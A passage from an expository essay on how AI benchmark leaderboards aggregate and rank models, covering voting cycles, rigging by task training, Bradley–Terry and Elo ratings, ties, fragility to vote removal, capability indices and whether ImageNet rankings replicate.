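If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, they also found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others by mean rank.

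Those counts come from a search for failures, so they don't show how common failures are. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

Any of three patterns guarantees a consistent ranking that also meets Arrow's conditions other than universality:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be placed along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
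- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that every metric puts one whole group above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is on top.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees require an odd number of metrics. To see why single-peaked rankings work, we can sort the metrics from left to right by where their top-ranked models lie on the line. The middle metric's top model beats any model further left, because the middle metric and every metric after it rank it higher. The same argument applies to models further right. With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. In the nine-task example, each of the original three models comes last on some tasks.

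The patterns are most common when the metrics measure almost the same thing:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics all check, in some form, whether an answer matches the correct one, so it is unsurprising that they agree. A ranking that balances accuracy against speed and length is more useful to many buyers, but it is also more likely to fail. The patterns were also rarer in larger sets of models, and most sets in the study had only three to five.

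When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, organisers can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Only four had one of the three patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had one model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

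Even where the method succeeds, it produces one ranking per dataset. Organisers still need another rule to combine those rankings.

### How many tasks a developer would have to rig

Besides independence, a ranking's robustness depends on how easily a developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's own tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks each model would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else.

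The table gives the median over all models on two leaderboards, HELM's results for MMLU and an Open LLM Leaderboard for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because a model gets the same credit for first place on a task whether it wins by 1 point or by 50. A perfect score on a hard task can raise a model's mean score much more than its mean win rate.

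But the typical model on a long list is far from first place, and manipulation matters most among models that are already competitive. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could reach first place under mean score by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority was therefore harder for strong contenders to manipulate. It also produced a clear winner on both leaderboards, despite the risk of cycles.

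The best rule depends on which kind of manipulation organisers expect. Mean win rate protects well against training on a few tasks, but a developer can still change the order by submitting extra models. Mean score protects well against extra submissions but less well against training on a few tasks.

### Leaving some systems unranked

Arrow's theorem assumes that the result must be a complete ranking. A partial order drops this assumption and can leave some pairs unranked. The simplest version puts one system above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The systems that no other system beats in this way form the Pareto front.

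Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, consider this approach too cautious. They give an example with three classifiers, here called P, Q and R, and report each one's accuracy and training time on four datasets:

| Classifier | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70, slow | 0.80, medium | 0.90, fast | 0.95, slow |
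| Q | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| R | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Q beats P on every dataset, but Q and R each beat the other on two, so both are on the Pareto front. If we ignore which dataset each result came from, R's results are 0.99 slow, 0.91 fast, 0.85 fast and 0.75 slow, and Q's are the same except that 0.96 replaces 0.99. Anyone who prefers higher accuracy and shorter times should therefore prefer R's set of results, however they weigh accuracy against time.

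This is an example of generalized stochastic dominance (GSD). One classifier dominates another if its average value is at least as high under every valid way of valuing the results. A valid valuation respects the order on every metric and, for metrics whose differences can be compared, such as accuracy, the size of those differences. The GSD-front is the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates. It is never larger than the Pareto front, and in the example it contains only R.

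The size of score differences can settle comparisons that order alone leaves open. In the earlier example of coding and translation tasks, neither X nor Y comes out ahead overall if scores only show order, but Y does if percentage points are comparable across the two tasks.

The method treats the datasets as interchangeable samples from one population. A buyer whose work resembles dataset 4 should still choose Q, which scores 0.96 there against R's 0.75.

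*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) had already used this kind of dominance to compare classifiers on 16 datasets. Jansen and colleagues applied the GSD-front to seven classifiers on 80 OpenML datasets. They treated differences in accuracy as comparable, but grouped training and prediction times into ordered categories because exact times depend on the computer. A simple decision tree dominated four of the other six classifiers. The front contained the decision tree, random forests and k-nearest neighbours.

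They also tested whether such results could be due to the choice of datasets. Support vector machines, one of the four dominated classifiers, were significantly undominated by four of their six rivals, but not by the decision tree or logistic regression. That conclusion would hold even if the results on about 7 of the 80 datasets changed arbitrarily. Someone choosing among the three classifiers on the front would still have to decide how much extra computing time a gain in accuracy is worth.

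## Building a scale from pairwise votes and task results

One vote between two answers shows only which one the voter preferred. But if voters choose A's answers over B's 60% of the time and C's over D's 80% of the time, they find A and B harder to tell apart than C and D, which suggests that A and B are closer in quality. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a method of measurement on this idea in 1927.

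Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe the model behind it. Each system has an average quality *μ*, but its apparent quality varies from one comparison to the next, and the voter picks whichever answer seems better at the time. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

probability that A beats B = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / *s*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two apparent qualities, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Working backwards, a 60% win rate means a gap of 0.25*s* and an 80% win rate means a gap of 0.84*s*. If *s* is the same for both pairs, C's lead over D is 3.3 times A's lead over B.

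### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena uses a similar model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each system a positive strength *π*:

probability that A beats B = *π*_A / (*π*_A + *π*_B)

The odds that A beats B are then *π*_A/*π*_B. Multiplying those odds by the odds that B beats C gives *π*_A/*π*_C, the odds that A beats C. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-odds add up like distances along a line.

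Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and C to D 80%. The odds are 1.5, 1.5 and 4. Multiplying them, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time, and that A beats D with odds of 9, or 90%. Thurstone's model with equal variation predicts 69% and 91%. Direct votes between these pairs can test the model. If voters preferred A to C only 55% of the time, no set of strengths would reproduce the win rates among A, B and C.

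Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the points that Arpad Elo made familiar in chess. A lead of *d* points means

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. If the organisers set B's rating to 1,300, the four systems get these ratings:

| System | Strength | Rating | Lead over the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1,370 | 70 |
| B | 6 | 1,300 | 70 |
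| C | 4 | 1,230 | 241 |
| D | 1 | 989 | – |

Multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary, as on any interval scale.

Analysts fit the model by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With these ratings, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The ratings of two systems that were never compared directly are still comparable, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. Elo's own method instead adjusts the ratings after every vote, so the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Each adjustment is a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. If the constant is 4, A gains 0.4 points for beating D and loses 3.6 for losing.

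### What a gap in points means to a user

| Lead in points | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 29 | 54.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On Arena's November list, Gemini 4 Carbon led the runner-up by 7 points, so it would win about 51 of 100 votes between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 29 points behind Carbon but would still win about 46 of 100 votes against it, and it cost a fifth as much per task.

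Models several ranks apart can differ so little that few users would notice. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the software behind the leaderboard, lists the top ten models from a fit to an older set of votes. The fourth-place model is rated 1,079.4 and the eighth-place model 1,071.3. The higher-rated model would win 51.2% of votes between them, and a lead of that size would need about 7,000 head-to-head votes to reach statistical significance. First and second place are 26 points apart, more than three times the gap between fourth and eighth.

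### Votes for a tie

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, which are common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes in which roughly 30–40% were ties.

The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each system. Two older models give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that voters declare a tie when the apparent difference is below a threshold, much like the coffee drinker who can't taste a hundredth of a sugar cube. Davidson's model of 1970 gives the tie its own strength, which depends on the strengths of both systems. For C against D, the probability that C wins is:

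- Rao–Kupper: *π*_C / (*π*_C + *νπ*_D)
- Davidson: *π*_C / (*π*_C + *π*_D + *ν*√(*π*_C*π*_D))

The constant *ν* controls how common ties are. Here are the predictions for C against D, with *ν* chosen so that two equal systems would tie in a third of votes:

| Model | C wins | Tie | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no ties | 80% | – | 20% |
| Rao–Kupper, *ν* = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Davidson, *ν* = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |

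In Davidson's model, C wins four times as often as it loses, however many ties there are. If we counted each tie in those results as half a win, C would get 71% of the credit, and its lead would shrink from 241 points to 159. The treatment of ties can therefore change the size of a gap without changing the order.

Both models use one constant for every pair of systems. Ameli and colleagues found that this produced errors of more than 10% in the number of ties on Arena. In their generalized model, *ν* varies from pair to pair, and each system has its own fitted tendency to tie. This cut the errors by a factor of about 100. Extra parameters always improve the fit to the votes used for fitting, so that figure alone doesn't show how well the model would predict new votes.

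A tie may also depend more on the question than on the systems. Tang and colleagues found that ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. The gap between two systems' ratings had almost no effect on how often they tied, although both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models predict fewer ties as the gap grows. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a tie usually improved predictions slightly. On votes about search tools, for example, a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, with ties still included in the test.

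Arena voters can also say that both answers are bad. Counting such a vote as a tie would treat two failures like two excellent answers, and dropping it would lose the record of both failures. Bradley–Terry ratings measure only differences between systems, so two systems could have the same ratings whether voters reject 5% or 50% of their answers. A leaderboard could keep this information by publishing each system's share of "both bad" votes.

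Replacing voters with an AI judge may hide these cases. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons, even though it could also declare one when both answers were poor.

### Voters who disagree

A single set of ratings assumes that all voters share one scale. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B 80% of the time and the other half prefer B to A 80% of the time. The pooled result is 50%, so A and B get equal ratings, although each group's votes alone would put them 241 points apart.

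In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes were cancelled out by another voter's opposite choice between the same two models. This is weak evidence of disagreement between groups, because about 72% of the votes would also cancel if every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model.

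The differences between languages are better evidence. When the researchers ranked the models separately for each language family, each of the top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4, one of the five, came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Grouping votes by task type made much less difference. Some of the language groups were small, though, and a few dozen votes can't rank 52 models reliably. The researchers also measured how well each ranking fitted the votes that produced it, which favours rankings made for small groups.

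Moondra and colleagues call the top 50 models on Arena's May list statistically indistinguishable because only 50 points separated first from fiftieth. They give the leader a 53% chance of winning a vote against the fiftieth model, but the formula gives 57%. That preference may have little practical significance for many users, but about 200 votes between the two models would be enough to detect it.

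Someone choosing a model can instead use a ranking based on votes in their own language, if there are enough votes. Moondra and colleagues suggest publishing a small set of rankings instead of one. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same level of accuracy.

### Cyclic judgments

Ratings on a line also can't represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time over equal numbers of votes, the best-fitting ratings are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

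AI judges produce such cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three language models to decide which of two people should get priority, using data on homelessness services and emergency departments. They measured consistency by counting circular triads, groups of three in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. With *n* cases, if case *i* wins *w*ᵢ comparisons:

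circular triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of circular triads to the largest number possible. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, there is one circular triad out of a possible two, so the coefficient is 0.5.

A judge is consistent if its votes contain no cycles, and repeatable if its rankings stay the same from run to run. A judge that voted according to a new random order on each run would be consistent, but its rankings would keep changing. One that always produced the same cycles would be repeatable but inconsistent. Of the three models, Llama was the most consistent and Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable.

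Pokharel and colleagues also simulated judgments from a Bradley–Terry model. As they added cases, consistency rose in the simulation but levelled off in the real judgments, which suggests that one score per person, spaced as in the simulation, doesn't explain the models' judgments.

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) try to remove cycles before fitting a scale. They reword each prompt several ways, have an AI judge compare every pair of models on each version, and discard the versions with too many cycles. The remaining verdicts fit a single scale better, but they describe only the prompts on which the judge was consistent. If the models are good at different things, the discarded cycles may be genuine.

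The filter also penalises intransitive ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. A judge who can't detect small differences would produce such ties even if the systems fit perfectly on a single scale.

The order in which a Bradley–Terry model ranks two systems can also depend on which other systems are compared. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks systems by total wins, just as mean win rate does. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, adding model 4 would therefore put model 2 ahead of model 1 under Bradley–Terry as well.

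### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check the result.

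Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both, it had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as saying that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise with other kinds of change. They found a new leader on the same dataset after removing five votes or reversing three. Both studies search for influential votes by approximation, so a smaller set might also work. Their counts can differ widely:

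| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals in Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals in Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

These results mostly show how small the leads were. Suppose A alone solves 25 of the 500 tasks on the invented benchmark and B alone solves 10. Deleting 16 of the 25 tasks that only A solves would put B first. If A led by only one task, deleting two would be enough, whether the test had 500 tasks or 50,000. The same happened in sport, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in an NBA ranking.

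MT-bench was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully designed questions help explain this. It also has only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

The removals were chosen for their effect, so they represent a worst case. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall order. It also took about 13 times as many targeted changes, on average, to put the lower of two neighbouring models so far ahead that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. A reader who already treats the top two models as tied need not worry much about the two votes, but if a leaderboard gives one of them sole first place, two careless votes could reverse that result.

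LMArena made a similar point about uncertainty when it answered another critique in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. A developer had submitted the same model twice, and the two entries received ratings of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena says the difference is within the expected noise because the confidence intervals overlap.

The critique also argued that developers gain by testing many private versions and releasing the best, a form of the winner's curse. LMArena estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes come in. An 11-point gain changes the chance of winning a vote by only 1.6 percentage points, but it is larger than Carbon's 7-point lead in November. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, the company said it would mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

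### From solved tasks to a scale

Task results can be used in the same statistical models as votes. If A solves a task that B fails, A wins the vote, and if both solve it or both fail, they tie. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 ranking methods, including Bradley–Terry, using 20 language models that attempted every question from four mathematics competitions 80 times. Depending on the competition, between 19 and 34 of the methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy, and most of the others came close.

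When every system attempts every task, then, a more elaborate model may add little to the order. It can change the gaps a great deal. Take the case where A alone solves 25 tasks, B alone solves 10 and the other 465 are ties:

| Treatment of ties | A's share of wins | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 51.5% | 10 points |
| Left out | 71.4% | 159 points |

If a Rasch model holds, the second figure is the right measure of ability. In that model, when only one of two systems solves a task, the odds that A was the one that solved it depend on the gap in ability and not on the task's difficulty. Adding very easy or very hard tasks produces more ties without changing those odds. The first figure describes how often A's advantage would show up on this mix of tasks.

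Rasch models belong to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The same approach can put AI systems on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as the results overlap enough.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine dozens of benchmarks into one index, building on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

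expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how much each extra index point adds. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3.

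The formula doesn't fix the zero or the unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. The result is an interval scale if the statistical model holds.

A lead on the index can also be expressed in time. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress.

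That figure is quite uncertain. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If both leaders' intervals were that wide and their errors were independent, the lead could be anything from about two weeks to eight months. The true range is probably narrower, because both scores depend on the same anchors and many of the same benchmarks.

A four-month lead also does not mean that a rival needs four months to catch up. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

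Both scores also have to come from the same fit. Llama 2-70B had 116.8 points in data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index and 113.6 in the later trend data, although the model hadn't changed. At 14 points a year, that difference equals almost three months.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent evaluator, uses a more familiar unit, time. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then finds the task length, called the time horizon, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take skilled people two hours, however quickly the system itself works.

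Human task time has a true zero, so the time horizon is on a ratio scale, but a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

### When "progress has sped up" is meaningful

On the Epoch index, the claim compares gains per year, so it needs an interval scale. Changing the zero or the unit can't affect it, but other recodings can. Suppose the best score rises from 130 to 136 in one year and to 150 in the next. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.21, the same models would be expected to score 50%, 78% and 99%:

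| Measure | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Index points | 6 | 14 |
| Percentage points on the benchmark | 28 | 21 |

Progress speeds up on the index and slows down on the benchmark. To conclude that capability sped up, rather than just progress on the index, we have to accept that the formula spaces capability correctly and that one dimension describes it well enough.

On METR's scale, a claim that progress is speeding up has to specify whether gains are counted in hours or doublings. If the time horizon grows from one hour to two in one year and to four the next, the yearly gain rises from one hour to two, but the horizon doubles each year. People who track doublings would call that steady progress, and would say it had sped up only if the doubling time got shorter. The human times also have to be comparable between short and long tasks, and the test needs enough long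 tasks to measure the best systems.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim on both scales, as well as on a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. It used the logarithm of the time horizon so that equal steps represented equal ratios. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted these best, with models trained to reason step by step improving about two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, the WeirdML index, a single straight line fitted best, although there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

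The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Those estimates assume a sudden change, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

The index and METR's time horizons aren't independent evidence, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the time horizons among the index's inputs. The three measures on which progress sped up all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

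## The case for ranks: orderings that replicate when scores do not

A claim that progress has sped up depends on the size of score differences. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that benchmarks are much better at putting models in order. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls rankings their "primary scientific export". The argument runs as follows:

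1. A scientific result should hold beyond the dataset that produced it.
2. A model's accuracy can change a great deal from one dataset to a similar one.
3. The order of the models mostly stays the same.
4. The order is therefore the main scientific result of a benchmark, and the accuracies are not.

Ranks also have no units and resist outliers, but Hardt's case rests on replication.

### Two rebuilt test sets

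The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers of the 2010s. Models sort photographs into 1,000 classes on ImageNet and tiny pictures into ten on CIFAR-10. Developers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, so the high scores might not have carried over to new images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr and asked at least ten crowd workers whether each one showed the intended object. They chose 10,000 photographs that the workers had accepted about as often as the originals, and checked each one by hand before running any models.

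All 67 models did worse on the new ImageNet images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the 64 neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points. On 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, 34 models lost between 2.9 and 15.4 points.

Sampling error was only about 1 point, so it can't explain drops this large. Overfitting to the old images is also an unlikely explanation. It should have hurt the later models most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from, but the more accurate models generally had smaller drops. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out overfitting that affected every model equally.

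Their leading explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the selection of images matters, they drew two more test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
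| Accepted most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A choice that few readers would notice therefore moved the average score by 14 points. This strongly supports Hardt's second premise.

### Kendall's rank correlation

To test the third premise, we need a measure of how well two orders agree. Kendall's rank correlation, written *τ*, compares them pair by pair:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

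Kendall's *τ* is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap is (1 − *τ*)/2. The four invented systems form six pairs, so a second leaderboard that swaps only A and B has a *τ* of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Like Spearman's coefficient, *τ* does not depend on how far apart the swapped systems' scores were.

In Recht and colleagues' published rankings, 39 of the 2,211 pairs of ImageNet models swapped, which gives a *τ* of 0.96. For CIFAR-10, 25 of 561 pairs swapped, and *τ* is 0.91. The order was therefore very stable overall, but not at the top of the ImageNet list. The first four places belonged to two versions each of the PNASNet and NASNet models:

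| Model | Original test | Matched new test | Test with at least 70% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, TensorFlow version | 82.9% (1st) | 72.2% (3rd) | 80.2% (2nd) |
| PNASNet, PyTorch version | 82.7% (2nd) | 72.1% (4th) | 80.3% (1st) |
| NASNet, TensorFlow version | 82.7% (3rd) | 72.2% (2nd) | 80.1% (3rd) |
| NASNet, PyTorch version | 82.5% (4th) | 72.2% (1st) | 80.0% (4th) |

The original and matched tests had different winners, and five of the six pairs among the top four swapped order. This barely lowers *τ* because every pair counts equally. Even a complete reversal of the top four would lower *τ* by only about 0.005.

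Adding weak models can also raise *τ* without making the top of the ranking more stable. Suppose A and B swap on a second test, and the organisers add six systems that finish far below D in the same order on both tests. There are now 45 pairs, and *τ* rises from 0.67 to 0.96.

A low *τ* can also mislead. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) used several measures to rank 16 models that match images with text. The rankings from two of these measures had a *τ* of 0.67, with 20 of the 120 pairs of models swapped. But the difference between the models was statistically clear on both measures in only one of those 20 pairs, so most of the disagreement could have been noise.

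### Gaps that replicate

Hardt's argument contrasts accuracies with order, but the gaps between models could replicate even if the accuracies don't. In Recht and colleagues' results, they largely did. A straight line fitted the ImageNet scores well:

new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2 points

A gain of 1 point on the old test therefore predicted a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it predicted 1.7 points.

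A rising straight line is an admissible transformation of an interval scale, so it preserves the relative sizes of gaps as well as the order. Here is what would happen to the invented leaderboard if its scores followed the ImageNet line, next to a case in which only the order survived:

| System | Original test | New test, on the line | New test, same order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 69.7% | 70% |
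| B | 78% | 66.4% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 63.1% | 49% |
| D | 60% | 46.4% | 48% |

On the line, C's lead over D is still five times B's lead over C, but in the last column the two leads are equal. *τ* is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

Over the full range of ImageNet scores, from 21% to 83%, the line fits better after a conversion that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce this pattern. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulties of the images follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Then

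accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

A harder test has a higher *μ*, but each classifier's skill stays the same. All the accuracies therefore fall, while the order and the relative gaps in skill don't change. For example, if *σ* stayed the same, a harder test that lowered A from 81% to 68% would lower D from 60% to 44%. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't present it as the true explanation.

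Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* (2024) found the same thing on a very different dataset. They matched only ImageNet's size and number of classes. They chose images from a noisy web crawl by how closely the surrounding captions matched each class, rather than using human labels, and trained six well-known ImageNet-era models from scratch on the new data. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, both the ranking and each model's relative improvement over its predecessors replicated.

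Score gaps don't always replicate as well as rank order does. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a study that rescored ImageNet models with expert labels, allowing several correct labels per image. The order stayed largely the same, but the gains from one model to the next shrank. The CIFAR-10 results also show that a gap can change in percentage points even when its relative size stays the same. Someone who sees only the old test can't know whether a 3-point lead will become 2 points or 5.

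The evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust the level of a score on a new dataset, but a weaker reason to stop reporting the gaps between scores.

### Large gaps replicate best

Orderings may replicate well because the models in these studies were far apart. The published ImageNet scores make it possible to check. This table groups all 2,211 pairs by the gap between their original scores, which Recht and colleagues rounded to one decimal place:

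| Gap on the original test | Pairs | Pairs that swapped on the matched new test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 points | 75 | 23 | 31% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 points | 69 | 8 | 12% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 points | 89 | 8 | 9% |
| More than 0.8 points | 1,978 | 0 | 0% |

About nine in ten pairs were more than 0.8 points apart, and none of these changed order. Almost a third of the closest pairs did, compared with the half expected by chance. The overall *τ* is high mostly because the list contained so many easy comparisons.

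ImageNot has the same limitation. Its six models were landmarks because each had clearly improved on earlier results, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lead of a few tenths of a point would replicate.

Sampling error alone would produce this pattern. Suppose the four invented systems take a second test with 500 new tasks of the same kind, and we know nothing about them except their first results. The chance that a pair keeps its order is about Φ(*z*/√2), where *z* is the pair's value from the earlier tests. The √2 accounts for sampling error in both sets of results.

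| Pair | Gap | *z* | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 points | 1.2 | 80% |
| B and C | 3 points | 1.1 | 79% |
| A and C | 6 points | 2.3 | 95% |
| C and D | 15 points | 5.1 | More than 99.9% |

The expected *τ* is about 0.84, but the chance that all four systems keep their places is about 59%. A test with different kinds of tasks would add more variation.

Berrar (2024) points out in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* that a p-value doesn't give these chances directly. On the same assumptions, a lead that barely reaches significance has a 92% chance of keeping its direction on a second test, but only a 50% chance of being significant again. Order is easier to replicate than significance, partly because it is a weaker claim.

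Chance also affects model training. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues found that the choice of data, the random starting point and the training settings all had a marked effect on results. Recht and colleagues mostly retested models that others had already trained, but a claim that one training method is better than another also has to hold when the models are retrained.

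So whether an order will replicate depends on the size of the gaps.

### Language models prepare differently

In both image studies, the models had the same training data. *Position* (2025), which argues against judging AI systems by tests designed for humans, considers this a condition for stable rankings. It also dismisses specific accuracy figures because small random fluctuations can easily change them, but random error was too small to explain the drops Recht and colleagues found.

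Language models usually don't meet the condition, as Hardt acknowledges in the essay. Developers train them on huge collections of text and often don't disclose the contents. One model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another, like a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

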